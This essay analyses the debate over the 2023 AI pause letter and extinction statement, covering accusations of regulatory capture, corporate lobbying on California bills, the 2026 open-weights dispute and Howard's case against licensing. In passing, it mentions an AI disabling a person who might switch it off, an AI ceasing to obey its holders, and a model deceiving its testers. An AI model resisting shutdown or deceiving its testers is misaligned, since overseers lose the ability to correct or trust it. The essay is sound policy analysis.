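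The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points, whereas distraction should have lowered that rating. The rise in the third experiment was smaller and could have been due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

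In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the adjustment, this difference just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051). It did not reappear in the larger third experiment, so it may have been a fluke, but critics would have predicted an effect like this.

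The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction for a few minutes doesn't make people stop caring about bias. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a year of headlines, because by 2024 even the control group had probably seen a good deal of coverage of AI doom. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while a legislator with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among them.

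### Did laws and money move?

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that concern about extinction had distracted policymakers from present harms. They pointed to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In California, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which had an interest in the answer, but these examples are easy to check.

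Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023, at the end of a summer when extinction dominated the news, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million to Gebru's institute. Foundations plan grants many months ahead, so these grants show only that funding did not collapse immediately.

Attention shifted most clearly towards the signatories' concerns at Britain's two-day AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues thought this focus natural for an international meeting, much as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than local air pollution. That is a reasonable defence of one summit, but the time ministers spent on catastrophic dangers was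 still time they could not spend on present harms.

A larger difficulty is that critics claimed present harms would have received more attention without the alarm. Testing that claim would require knowing what governments would have done in 2023 if neither text had been published. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, treats the question as unsettled. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

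Supporters of open models worried less about a shortage of attention than about a conflict between remedies. Richards and colleagues gave the example of a rule against openly releasing models or training data. Such a rule would make sense to anyone trying to prevent an AI system from spreading beyond human control, but it could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies keep a monopoly. Hendrycks's "yes/and" doesn't resolve a case like this, because a regulator must either allow or forbid a company to publish a particular set of weights.

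## Did the signatories have hidden commercial or ideological motives?

A rule against publishing weights would benefit companies that sell access to closed models, because it would rid them of free competitors. In 2023 some open-model advocates concluded that the warnings about extinction were intended to eliminate this competition. They accused the heads of leading laboratories of seeking regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules for their own benefit. They accused other signatories of serving an ideology or of unintentionally helping the companies.

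Nobody can observe Sam Altman's motives directly, but some of these accusations can be tested. Corporate lobbying leaves evidence, and in April 2023 two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The most elaborate accusation came from Marc Andreessen on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay of nearly 7,000 words on his venture capital firm's website (Andreessen, 2023). He said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023).

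Andreessen spent most of the essay praising AI, which he expected to give every child a tutor and every scientist an assistant. He wrote that people own and control AI "like any other technology". He rejected fears that it would kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or make inequality worse. He accepted that bad people would misuse it, but thought existing laws covered most of what they might do.

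Andreessen borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle to explain why so many people were alarmed about AI. Yandle had pointed out in 1983 that Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they wanted people to stop drinking, while bootleggers supported them because they wanted to sell illegal alcohol without competition from shops. Andreessen's Baptists sincerely believed that AI was dangerous. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a small cartel of AI vendors and kept out start-ups and open-source projects. He expected only the bootleggers to get what they wanted.

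Andreessen also criticized the Baptists. He wrote that he would not normally question such people's motives but was doing so because their position was so extreme. He argued that some of them were paid to predict doom and were therefore bootleggers in disguise, and he compared others to members of a cult.

Yandle's phrase usefully describes how a law can gather support, but it has no bearing on whether the law is a good idea. Alcohol damaged people's livers regardless of who profited from banning it. Even if Andreessen correctly classified every signatory as a Baptist or a bootlegger, he would still have needed a separate argument that the Baptists were wrong about AI.

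### LeCun and Ng accuse the laboratories

In October, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit, Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that technology leaders who called for regulation "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". He blamed a "superiority complex" that made some companies think only they could be trusted to develop AI, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*.

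Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, asked LeCun on X, formerly Twitter, for "arguments rather than acronyms" and wrote that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the case for existential risk. Tegmark was hinting at a commercial motive as well. On 29 October LeCun replied that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were the ones "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. DailyAI reproduced the exchange.

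LeCun made different accusations against different people who were worried about AI. He told Tegmark that Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition to those who are lobbying for a ban" on open research. Two days later he wrote to Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business. In Andreessen's terms, LeCun thought the three scientists were Baptists and the three executives were bootleggers. Later on 31 October he was less careful, boasting that at least one big technology company, by which he meant his employer, Meta, was releasing open models and "not lying about AI existential risk".

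In an interview published by the Australian Financial Review on 30 October, Andrew Ng said that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" and that lobbyists were using that fear as a weapon to argue for laws that would badly damage open source. Business Insider reported that he was especially worried this fear would lead governments to license AI. The Australian Financial Review's headline said he had accused big technology companies of "lying", which is stronger than the words the newspaper quoted. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) noted that he had not named anyone.

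Companies had a reason to fear open models. In May 2023 someone leaked a memo by a Google engineer who thought open-source developers were overtaking both Google and OpenAI. DailyAI quoted his complaint that open-source developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. But he advised Google to work with them and learn from them, and nothing in the memo suggests that Google used talk of extinction to suppress competition from open models.

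### Effective altruists and Elon Musk

In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Daniel Jeffries, a writer who once worked for the open-source software company Red Hat, blamed a wider group, a loose alliance of "gamers, breakers and legal moat makers". He singled out the founder of Inflection AI, who had 22,000 advanced chips and, according to Jeffries, wanted to outlaw high-end open-source work so that nobody could compete with him. Jeffries also attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. He called it "Ineffective Altruism", said it had joined up with doomsday cultists, and noted that one of its stars was Sam Bankman-Fried, who had run a huge cryptocurrency fraud.

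The links that Jeffries complained about exist. The Center for AI Safety had received grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Many effective altruists had worried about AI for years, but they had been writing books and blog posts about it all that time, so they had not hidden their motive. Foundations usually pay for work they believe in. A grant from effective altruists is a reason to check an organisation's claims, as is a grant from anybody else with strong opinions. Bankman-Fried's crimes do not affect whether people can control a superintelligent machine.

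Jeffries wrote that most of the people he opposed were "not bad people" but well-intentioned extremists. He declined to discuss their arguments, saying that nobody has to debate a person who screams that carrots are poison. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made both the ideological and the commercial charge, writing that a "quasi-religious ideology" had no scientific basis and that big technology companies were using it to strengthen their position.

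Some suspected that Elon Musk signed the pause letter to gain time for his own AI company. He had incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter, and announced it publicly in July. The pause would have held back OpenAI, while a newcomer could have bought chips, hired researchers and trained a model up to the level of GPT-4. Reuters also reported that Musk's foundation was the main funder of the Future of Life Institute.

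It is reasonable to suspect that Musk signed the letter to slow OpenAI down for the benefit of his own company, and the suspicion would be serious if his were the only signature. But he had been warning people about AI since at least 2014, long before he had a company that needed to catch up, and in August 2024 he supported a California safety bill that would have covered his own models. He may well have both feared AI and wanted OpenAI to slow down. The institute's staff, not Musk, wrote the letter.

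### What Hinton and Hassabis answered

Hinton replied on 31 October that Ng was calling the danger a "big-tech conspiracy". Hinton wrote that his own departure from Google did not fit that claim, because he had left so that he could speak freely about the danger.

Ng had accused only some companies of spreading fear, which could be true even if Hinton was sincere. But Hinton showed that the fear also had sources outside the companies. He had given up a position at one of the firms that supposedly benefited from it, and he kept saying the same thing. LeCun implicitly conceded this by using the word "inadvertently", since a person can help a lobbyist inadvertently only if he has some other reason for what he says.

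Hassabis answered the same day in a CNBC interview, which NBC Chicago carried as *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and said, "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann." He listed three kinds of risk: present harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term problem of keeping AGI under control. He wanted governments to start addressing the last of these early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

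Hassabis's denial is weak evidence by itself, because he was the one accused. He also described misuse as a question about the "proliferation of these systems and access to these systems", and rules about proliferation and access would affect open models most. DeepMind was advising the British government on AI at the time. So LeCun was right that Hassabis was trying to influence policy in a direction that could hurt open developers, but LeCun offered no evidence that Hassabis was insincere about the risks.

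### Who signed which text?

According to early press reports, nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic had signed the pause letter, although a few DeepMind researchers had. This counts against the claim that AI companies invented the danger to shut out competitors, since one would then expect them to have backed both texts.

The extinction statement fits both this accusation and the charge of advertising better than the pause letter does. All three executives LeCun named signed it, and Altman did so two weeks after he asked the Senate for licensing. The statement would have been very useful to anyone who wanted to frighten legislators into passing a licensing law.

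But many signatories were professors who didn't work for AI companies, and some, like Stuart Russell, had been worried since before ChatGPT existed. The executives may have found the professors' concern useful, but they didn't create it.

### What signatories told two MIT students

The best evidence about the motives of ordinary signatories comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for a course at MIT. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories of the pause letter whose email addresses were public. They also emailed nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, because messages from a matching MIT address were sure to reach their inboxes. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 signatories, and the others filled in one of two online forms. The respondents lived on five continents and included retired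 academics, active researchers, law professors and heads of companies.

Hardly any of the signatories expected a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he did not believe that anybody who signed the letter expected one. Some disagreed with the text, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but he expected the names at the top to get the letter noticed.

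A large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and that people should deal with the clear and present danger. One exception was James Koppel, who had studied programming tools at MIT and thought that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

Several people signed to get the attention of regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics at the University of British Columbia, hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose ground to the others. Almost everyone thought that companies were releasing systems they did not understand. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge would not just build one and let the public try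 it.

Of the seven claims in the two texts, these people mostly agreed with claim 2, that developers cannot understand or reliably control their systems, and claim 3, that the laboratories are in a dangerous race. All of them wanted some regulation, the general idea of claim 5. They were divided about loss of control and had little faith in the pause.

Many also feared that a few companies would become too powerful, a fear that LeCun said kept him awake at night. Reiner thought that some firms were close to being more powerful than the largest nation states. These beliefs are hard to reconcile with the claim that the signatories were helping OpenAI build a cartel. The signatories were less sympathetic to LeCun's position on open models. Phillip Isola, an MIT professor who had supported open-source technology all his life, found it "deeply uncomfortable" to think about whether systems like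 GPT-4 should be open. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, did not think that very large models needed to be accessible to the public.

The study has obvious weaknesses. Three quarters of the people the students wrote to did not contribute, nobody reviewed the paper before publication, and the interviewees approved the way it presented them. A signatory with a hidden commercial motive would not have admitted it to two undergraduates. The study also covers only the pause letter, so it provides no evidence about Altman, Hassabis or Amodei. But the accusers had no comparable evidence about anybody's motives, and the study describes people signing an open letter they half agreed with because they wanted something done, which is ordinary. A critic could fairly complain that the signatories gave readers a false idea of how many experts wanted a pause.

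### What the companies lobbied for in 2023 and 2024

One can also check LeCun's accusation against how companies responded to proposed AI laws. If they wanted to regulate open models out of existence, one would expect them to have supported strict laws.

Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023 is the best evidence that the signatories had hidden commercial motives. He asked for a licensing agency while his company was ahead of its competitors. But he proposed licences only above a threshold of capability, and he said new rules should not stop the work of small companies, researchers and open-source projects. The open models of 2023 would have been below any threshold he was likely to have in mind, though the more capable ones that LeCun and Ng hoped for would eventually have crossed it.

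Narayanan and his colleagues thought that proposals like Altman's would strengthen the companies making them. A reader of AI Snake Oil asked in the comments why, since oversight by a government agency ought to limit a company's power. That depends on what the licence costs. OpenAI could easily pay a million dollars for tests and lawyers, but a volunteer group might have to give up. If only companies that have already spent a hundred million dollars on a model need a licence, the cost doesn't protect them from volunteers, though it may still protect them from each other, or from a company like Meta that wants to give such a model away.

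Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before to soften the AI Act. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", a classification that would have subjected it to much stricter requirements. In May 2023 Altman told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, though he took this back within days.

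Critics can explain OpenAI's differing positions in Brussels and Washington by arguing that the company wanted light rules for the products it was already selling and heavy rules for the models that others would build later. Altman's defenders can explain them too, because someone who thinks GPT-3 is harmless but a future system may be dangerous would ask for the same things. The European lobbying shows that OpenAI looked after its own interests, but not whether Altman believed the extinction statement.

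California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, provided a clearer test of motive. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to test them for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and take precautions against it. Many open-model advocates, including LeCun and Ng, fought the bill because they thought no company would dare to release weights if it might be liable for what strangers did with them. If OpenAI and Google had wanted to get rid of open competitors, supporting the bill would have been a way to do it.

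OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate such risks, and Google and Meta lobbied against the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Hinton and Bengio, the sincere believers or "Baptists" in this argument, supported the bill throughout. Most of the supposed "bootleggers", the companies said to want regulation for profit, sided with Andreessen, whose firm campaigned against it.

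OpenAI may have preferred a federal law because it expected to have more influence on it, or because it expected Congress to do nothing. Either motive would be self-interested, but in a different way from the one LeCun and Ng described, since a company that avoids regulation altogether leaves its open competitors unregulated too. The executives who signed the extinction statement also had no common plan for legislation. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in early 2026.

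Anthropic fits the accusation best, because it has supported more regulation than its competitors and has never released the weights of its main models. But the laws it endorsed were not aimed at small rivals. SB 53, the narrower bill that California passed in 2025 with Anthropic's support, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### What the accusers stood to gain

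LeCun worked for Meta when he accused Meta's competitors of self-interest. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* explained that if developers everywhere built on Meta's open Llama models, Llama could become a kind of operating system for AI, like Google's Android for phones, and Meta could earn money from services around it. Mark Zuckerberg said much the same in 2024, when he wrote that Meta could afford to give its models away because selling access to them was not its business. The licence for Llama 2, released in July 2023, required any company whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which affected almost nobody except Meta's largest rivals.

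The Decoder doubted that LeCun was just repeating his employer's strategy, since he could have worked anywhere and may have been the one who talked Meta into openness. Later events support this. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun recalled that Meta's leaders debated every week whether to open Llama 2, and that he and the technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, argued vehemently for it until Zuckerberg agreed. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and didn't change his mind. Hinton offered the same kind of evidence about himself, so anyone who accepts it from one of them should accept it from the other.

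Meta has been less consistent about openness. In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark without its weights, though it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August. When an interviewer suggested to LeCun that people no longer saw Meta as carrying the torch for openness, he answered with a pun on PyTorch, the programming tool Meta had given away years earlier. Meta seems to have been open when openness suited it. This doesn't weaken its 2023 arguments, but it makes LeCun's remark about the one honest big technology company look naive.

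LeCun now benefits when investors believe that large language models are a dead end, because his company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to them. It raised €1 billion in venture capital in a single day in 2026, TechCentral.ie reported. He also advises the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM founded in December 2023 to promote open AI. In the week the alliance launched, The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) reported that technology leaders who called for regulation disagreed about what the rules should be and were lobbying hard to make them work in their favour.

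Hugging Face, whose staff were among the best-known critics of both texts, makes its money by hosting models and selling computing power and other services to the people who use them. A law that discouraged the release of weights would leave it with less to host. In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia can sell more chips if thousands of organisations run their own models. Nobody could have known about the sale in 2023, but the price suggests how much the free circulation of models can be worth.

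Andreessen's interests are the most complicated. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, which would have to pay to comply with new rules, and he sits on Meta's board. Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, suggested that he had turned to AI because the cryptocurrency boom his firm had promoted was over. But TechCrunch had reported in April 2023 that the firm was buying shares in OpenAI, which would have risen in value if OpenAI had become part of a government-approved cartel. An investor with such varied holdings will profit from many different laws, so critics can attribute nearly any opinion the investor holds to one investment or another.

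### When does a motive matter?

A person's motives have no bearing on whether their argument is sound. Russell's argument that a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to disable the person who might switch it off would be just as sound if he owned shares in OpenAI. Likewise, Andreessen's investments are no reason to reject his point, known to economists for decades, that licensing can protect established firms.

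Motives matter when someone asks to be taken on trust. Lawyers question witnesses about money because the jury did not see the events and has to decide how far to trust the testimony. The extinction statement relies almost entirely on trust in its signatories, since the Center for AI Safety gave no argument and offered the names of experts instead. So LeCun and Ng were entitled to ask what those experts stood to gain.

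A signature is evidence of danger only to the extent that the person would be more likely to sign if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive would sign with a probability of 0.8 whether or not the danger was real, because signing is good for business either way. His signature provides no information. If a professor with nothing to sell would sign with a probability of 0.6 if the danger was real and 0.1 if it was not, her signature should multiply a reader's odds that the danger is real by six, the ratio of the two probabilities.

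A commercial motive could make the executives' signatures on the extinction statement worthless as evidence of the danger. The signatures would be evidence against the danger only if the executives were less likely to sign if it were real than if it weren't. The executives' motives also don't affect how much weight the professors' signatures deserve, so proof that Altman was a cynic would be a reason to ignore only him.

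The professors' signatures can't be treated as independent evidence, because many of the professors had read the same books and trusted the same colleagues. Three hundred people convinced by one argument provide little more evidence than the argument itself. Other disinterested experts, such as Melanie Mitchell and Arvind Narayanan, disagreed with the signatories, and a reader who counts Hinton's testimony has to count theirs too.

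The accusers' claims deserve the same scrutiny. Ng and LeCun said that companies were acting in bad faith but published no memo, email or witness account to prove it. Their opinion still carries some weight because they knew the people involved, and Ng had taught Altman at Stanford. However, LeCun worked for a competitor of all three men he named.

Motives also matter to a legislator deciding the details of a law. When a company proposes a threshold, a test or an exemption, it is sensible to ask how it would affect the company, even if everyone there is sincere, because people who want a safer world tend to think of rules they could easily comply with themselves. Ng's warning about lobbyists is good advice here, even if AI really might cause human extinction.

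### The accusation in 2026

In June 2026, at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, LeCun repeated the accusation, this time against companies like Anthropic. French Tech Journal reported him saying that they were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". He again spoke of a "superiority complex", which he now saw in the idea that only a few people are capable of controlling AI.

The matter became urgent in July, when the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose weights anyone could download, came close to the best American systems. Reports suggested some US officials were considering banning American companies from using such models. Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the open-weights letter, and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

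| Company | Extinction statement, 2023 | California's SB 1047, 2024 | Open-weights letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive signed | Opposed | Signed |
| Google | Head of Google DeepMind signed | Opposed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Chief executive signed | Cautiously favourable after changes | Did not sign |
| Meta | Leaders did not sign | Opposed | Signed |

In October 2023 LeCun had accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of the same scheme. Less than three years later, two of the three had formally taken the side of open weights. They may have had commercial reasons for that too. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, which also signed, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure, which is something we would all welcome". Replit buys AI from other companies, so it benefits from cheaper models, and Catasta was frank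 about this.

Amodei replied to the accusation on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website, writing that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using them would protect Anthropic from competition, but said the ban would not stop terrorists or hostile states, which it would be unlikely to cover.

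He then listed what Anthropic does lobby for. It wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China and to crack down on chip smuggling. It wants action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. It also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities.

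LeCun's accusation is false if it means that Anthropic has asked for a law against open models. No such proposal is known, and Amodei rejected a ban that would have helped his business. But all three of his measures would hinder the Chinese laboratories that release the strongest open models. A testing rule could also affect open and closed developers differently, even if its wording were the same for both. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add filters until the model passes, but a developer who publishes weights can't rely on filters because users can remove them. So a dangerous capability that Anthropic could address with some extra engineering might prevent another developer from releasing an open model at all. Whether that is fair depends on how dangerous the capability is, which Amodei said the tests should determine.

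The other proposals that summer did not amount to a joint campaign either. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) compared them. Hassabis suggested an industry-funded standards body, supervised by the federal government, that would test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary but could eventually become binding. A body funded by the companies it examines is clearly at risk of regulatory capture, so open developers would have good reason to ask who sits on it. Zuckerberg wanted everyone to have access to a "personal superintelligence" so that a handful of companies and governments would not control the future, though people can use a model without having its weights. Altman backed open models while selling closed ones, and told the White House that government, not any single company, should control the tools for slowing AI down. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for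 mandatory national safety rules.

LeCun made a milder version of his case at the United Nations in New York on 23 June (date from Richardson, 2026, *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*). He attributed the exaggerated warnings to "some people in the industry and academia" and said he disagreed with some of his friends about them. The United Nations transcript contains no accusation that any company was lying or lobbying.

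His argument was about the effects of restricting access, whatever the reason. He expected AI assistants to supply almost all the information people receive, and he said no AI system can be unbiased. If a few companies in California and China owned all the assistants, he argued, they would influence what everyone else reads, which languages survive online and which political opinions seem normal. He thought people need many different assistants for the same reason they need many different newspapers, and that only an open model that anyone could adapt would provide them.

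This is a better argument than the one about lobbying, because it would hold even if Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had only good motives. It doesn't refute claim 6, however, since having too few assistants would make the world worse but wouldn't cause extinction. To decide between the two dangers, one would have to know how large each is, and LeCun addressed the danger of extinction by saying that it was overstated.

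He also described the victory of open platforms as inevitable. He recalled that in the 1990s a company that wanted to run a website had to buy proprietary machines and software from firms such as Sun Microsystems, but that cheap hardware and open-source software replaced them within a few years. If the market favors open platforms that strongly, a handful of companies could keep control of AI only with the help of the law, which may be why he is so suspicious of anyone who proposes AI laws. He did not voice that suspicion at the United Nations, but at least one sympathetic listener did. Belshaw posted the speech on his website with an introduction saying that fears about AI were overblown, "probably to ensure that regulation destroys legitimate Open Source AI alternatives".

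## What was the substantive case that openness is safer than restriction?

Open-model advocates were already warning about concentrated power in 2023, before LeCun voiced the same fear at the United Nations. They argued that restricting AI was itself dangerous, because it would leave a powerful technology with a few people and take it away from those who could defend everyone else. LAION touched on this argument in its March petition. Jeremy Howard developed it further, first in a short essay with two academics on the day of the extinction statement, then in a much longer essay of his own in July.

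### A reply on the same day

The short essay by Lazar and colleagues is mainly about claim 7. They took "global priorities" to mean the most important and urgent problems humanity faces. They accepted that AI progress in 2023 might have made it more likely that a future system would go rogue and wipe out humanity, but they thought other AI risks were as important and much more urgent.

They objected to the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" because it suggests a machine acting by itself. They argued that any harm a rogue AI might one day do is far more likely to come from a "rogue human" with an AI's help, and much sooner. They also thought history showed that the people who control a technology are more dangerous than the technology, because they use it to gather wealth and power. In their view, the executives who had signed the extinction statement were best placed to do this, and the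 regulations those executives wanted would strengthen their position.

Lazar and colleagues also asked why the signatories had singled out extinction. They argued that other threats were already urgent in May 2023, when COVID was still spreading, Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. If the signatories believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they wrote, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Lazar and colleagues supposed that most signatories instead expected runaway AI only after an unforeseeable scientific advance. In that case, they argued, society should start with harms that were already visible, such as growing inequality and the use of AI by power-hungry governments.

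They wanted institutions that would reduce present risks and be ready for new ones as researchers learned more. They asked why anyone should expect society to manage a future AI if it would not do the hard work of managing today's. This seems right up to a point. A regulator that has spent five years auditing hospital software has trained staff and legal powers that a new regulator would lack. But only some of the skills carry over. An auditor who can measure bias in a hiring tool may not know how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers.

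Lazar and colleagues did not mention open weights, and their essay fits awkwardly with Howard's wider views. If the more likely danger is a malicious person with a capable AI, publishing the weights of capable models could increase that danger. Lazar and colleagues also wanted to ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building "god-like AI" at all, a question closer to the pause letter than to LAION's petition.

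### Is extinction too far off to be urgent?

Within days, a technologist on a sabbatical to study extinction risk published a point-by-point rebuttal. The technologist first argued that extinction matters more than inequality or concentrated power because it is final, whereas people can recover from the other two. The signatories also considered malicious people a possible cause of extinction. But how much attention a risk deserves also depends on how likely it is and whether people can do anything about it. And people might not recover from concentrated power if their rulers had AI to monitor the population and fight on the rulers' behalf.

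The technologist was more convincing on urgency. Hassabis expected AGI within a decade and Hinton within 20 years, and making it safe might be one of the hardest problems people have ever faced. If a danger is 15 years away and preparing for it takes 20, people are already late. Lazar and colleagues left out this possibility when they offered the signatories a choice between believing that current systems might kill everyone and admitting that the problem could wait.

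The technologist said the companies did not simply shut down because they faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which less careful companies would take the lead if the more careful ones stopped. This explains why an executive might refuse to stop alone, but not why the executives who signed the extinction statement had not publicly asked for everyone to stop together, as the Future of Life Institute had two months earlier. The technologist also denied that the signatories had acted for personal gain, pointing to Hinton's resignation from Google, but had no answer to the argument that work on present harms would prepare institutions for later ones.

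The technologist suggested a remedy modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Such an agency could not track a model whose weights anyone can download, so supporters of this remedy would have trouble accepting open release of the most capable models.

### Howard's case against licensing

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued against that kind of remedy. His essay began as a review of "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper by a group that included many people connected to OpenAI and Google. The paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models, enforced by a regulator that might license their release and perhaps their training. Howard discussed his objections with more than 70 experts, and Yo Shavit, who co-wrote the white paper, helped him strengthen them.

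His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A model like GPT-4 is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that people won't do harm with it.
2. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service, such as a chatbot that the company controls.
3. People inside the company still have the full model. They can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build better models, so their lead over everyone else grows.
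4. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, everyone who wants power will try to get full access, by training a model, stealing one or taking charge of an organisation that has one.
5. Those who succeed could become more powerful than any state. Howard thought that such differences in power had historically led to violence and the subjection of whole societies.

He argued that licensing would do the most damage in the future it was meant for. If AI keeps improving until it is the strongest force in human history, licensing gives that force to a handful of people. If AI stops improving before it can threaten society, licensing is unnecessary and will perhaps hand a few companies a valuable market, which would be a shame but bearable.

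Howard wanted governments to regulate what people do with AI, as they mostly do with other tools, and to make builders disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Some connections would need safety checks in advance. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, he would secure the printers, which would be a big job but a much smaller one than restricting the world's computers. He also expected AI to help find such weak points.

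The first step in Howard's argument is correct, and people who favour restriction agree with it. He conceded that an open model could never offer the safety guarantees of an identical model behind a company's filters, because anyone could retrain the open one. But he denied that the filters' benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

The steps about power are less secure. Howard believed that models would inevitably leak, but also that licensing would concentrate them in a few hands. If they leak to everyone, nobody has a monopoly. He would presumably reply that they leak unevenly, which is plausible for a while. But his list of people who would end up with full access includes anyone with a friend willing to pass on a copy, as well as big companies, governments and organised crime, and access that spreads between friends doesn't seem much like feudalism.

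Howard also said little about loss of control. He wrote that models "don't do anything themselves" and cannot cause harm until somebody uses them, and that developing one therefore cannot be harmful. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing. Testing is a kind of use, so Howard's statement can be literally true, but it doesn't help a regulator decide when to step in. In his second future, AI is more powerful than anything else on earth yet remains a tool that obeys whoever holds it. Someone who believes claim 1 would question whether such an AI would remain obedient.

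### Would licensing mean watching everyone's computer?

Howard's other main objection was that a licensing rule would be useless without surveillance. He put the cost of GPT-4 at about $100 million, which hundreds of companies and most governments could afford, so a company refused a licence could train a model anyway. People without that much money could pool their machines over the internet. He pointed out that gamers owned the same kind of chips as AI developers, and more of them in total. Volunteers had already lent their computers to Folding@Home, which simulates proteins, and SETI@Home, which searched for signals from extraterrestrials.

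To stop all of this, every chip maker would have to build monitoring into its products. Howard quoted Shavit, who had studied such monitoring and thought that exhaustive enforcement would mean policing what private citizens did with their own computers. Shavit called this "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

This is a strong argument against a rule meant to prevent every unlicensed model, but most laws don't try to prevent every violation. Tax law is still useful even though inspectors miss a good deal of undeclared income. A regulator could watch the few data centres able to train the largest models and leave home computers alone, which would delay and reduce the spread of dangerous models without ending it. Howard mentioned promising research on training over the internet, but gave no example of volunteers using it to produce a model comparable to GPT-4. If volunteers could do this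 cheaply, the regulator would have to choose between intrusive monitoring and giving up, and his objection would be much stronger.

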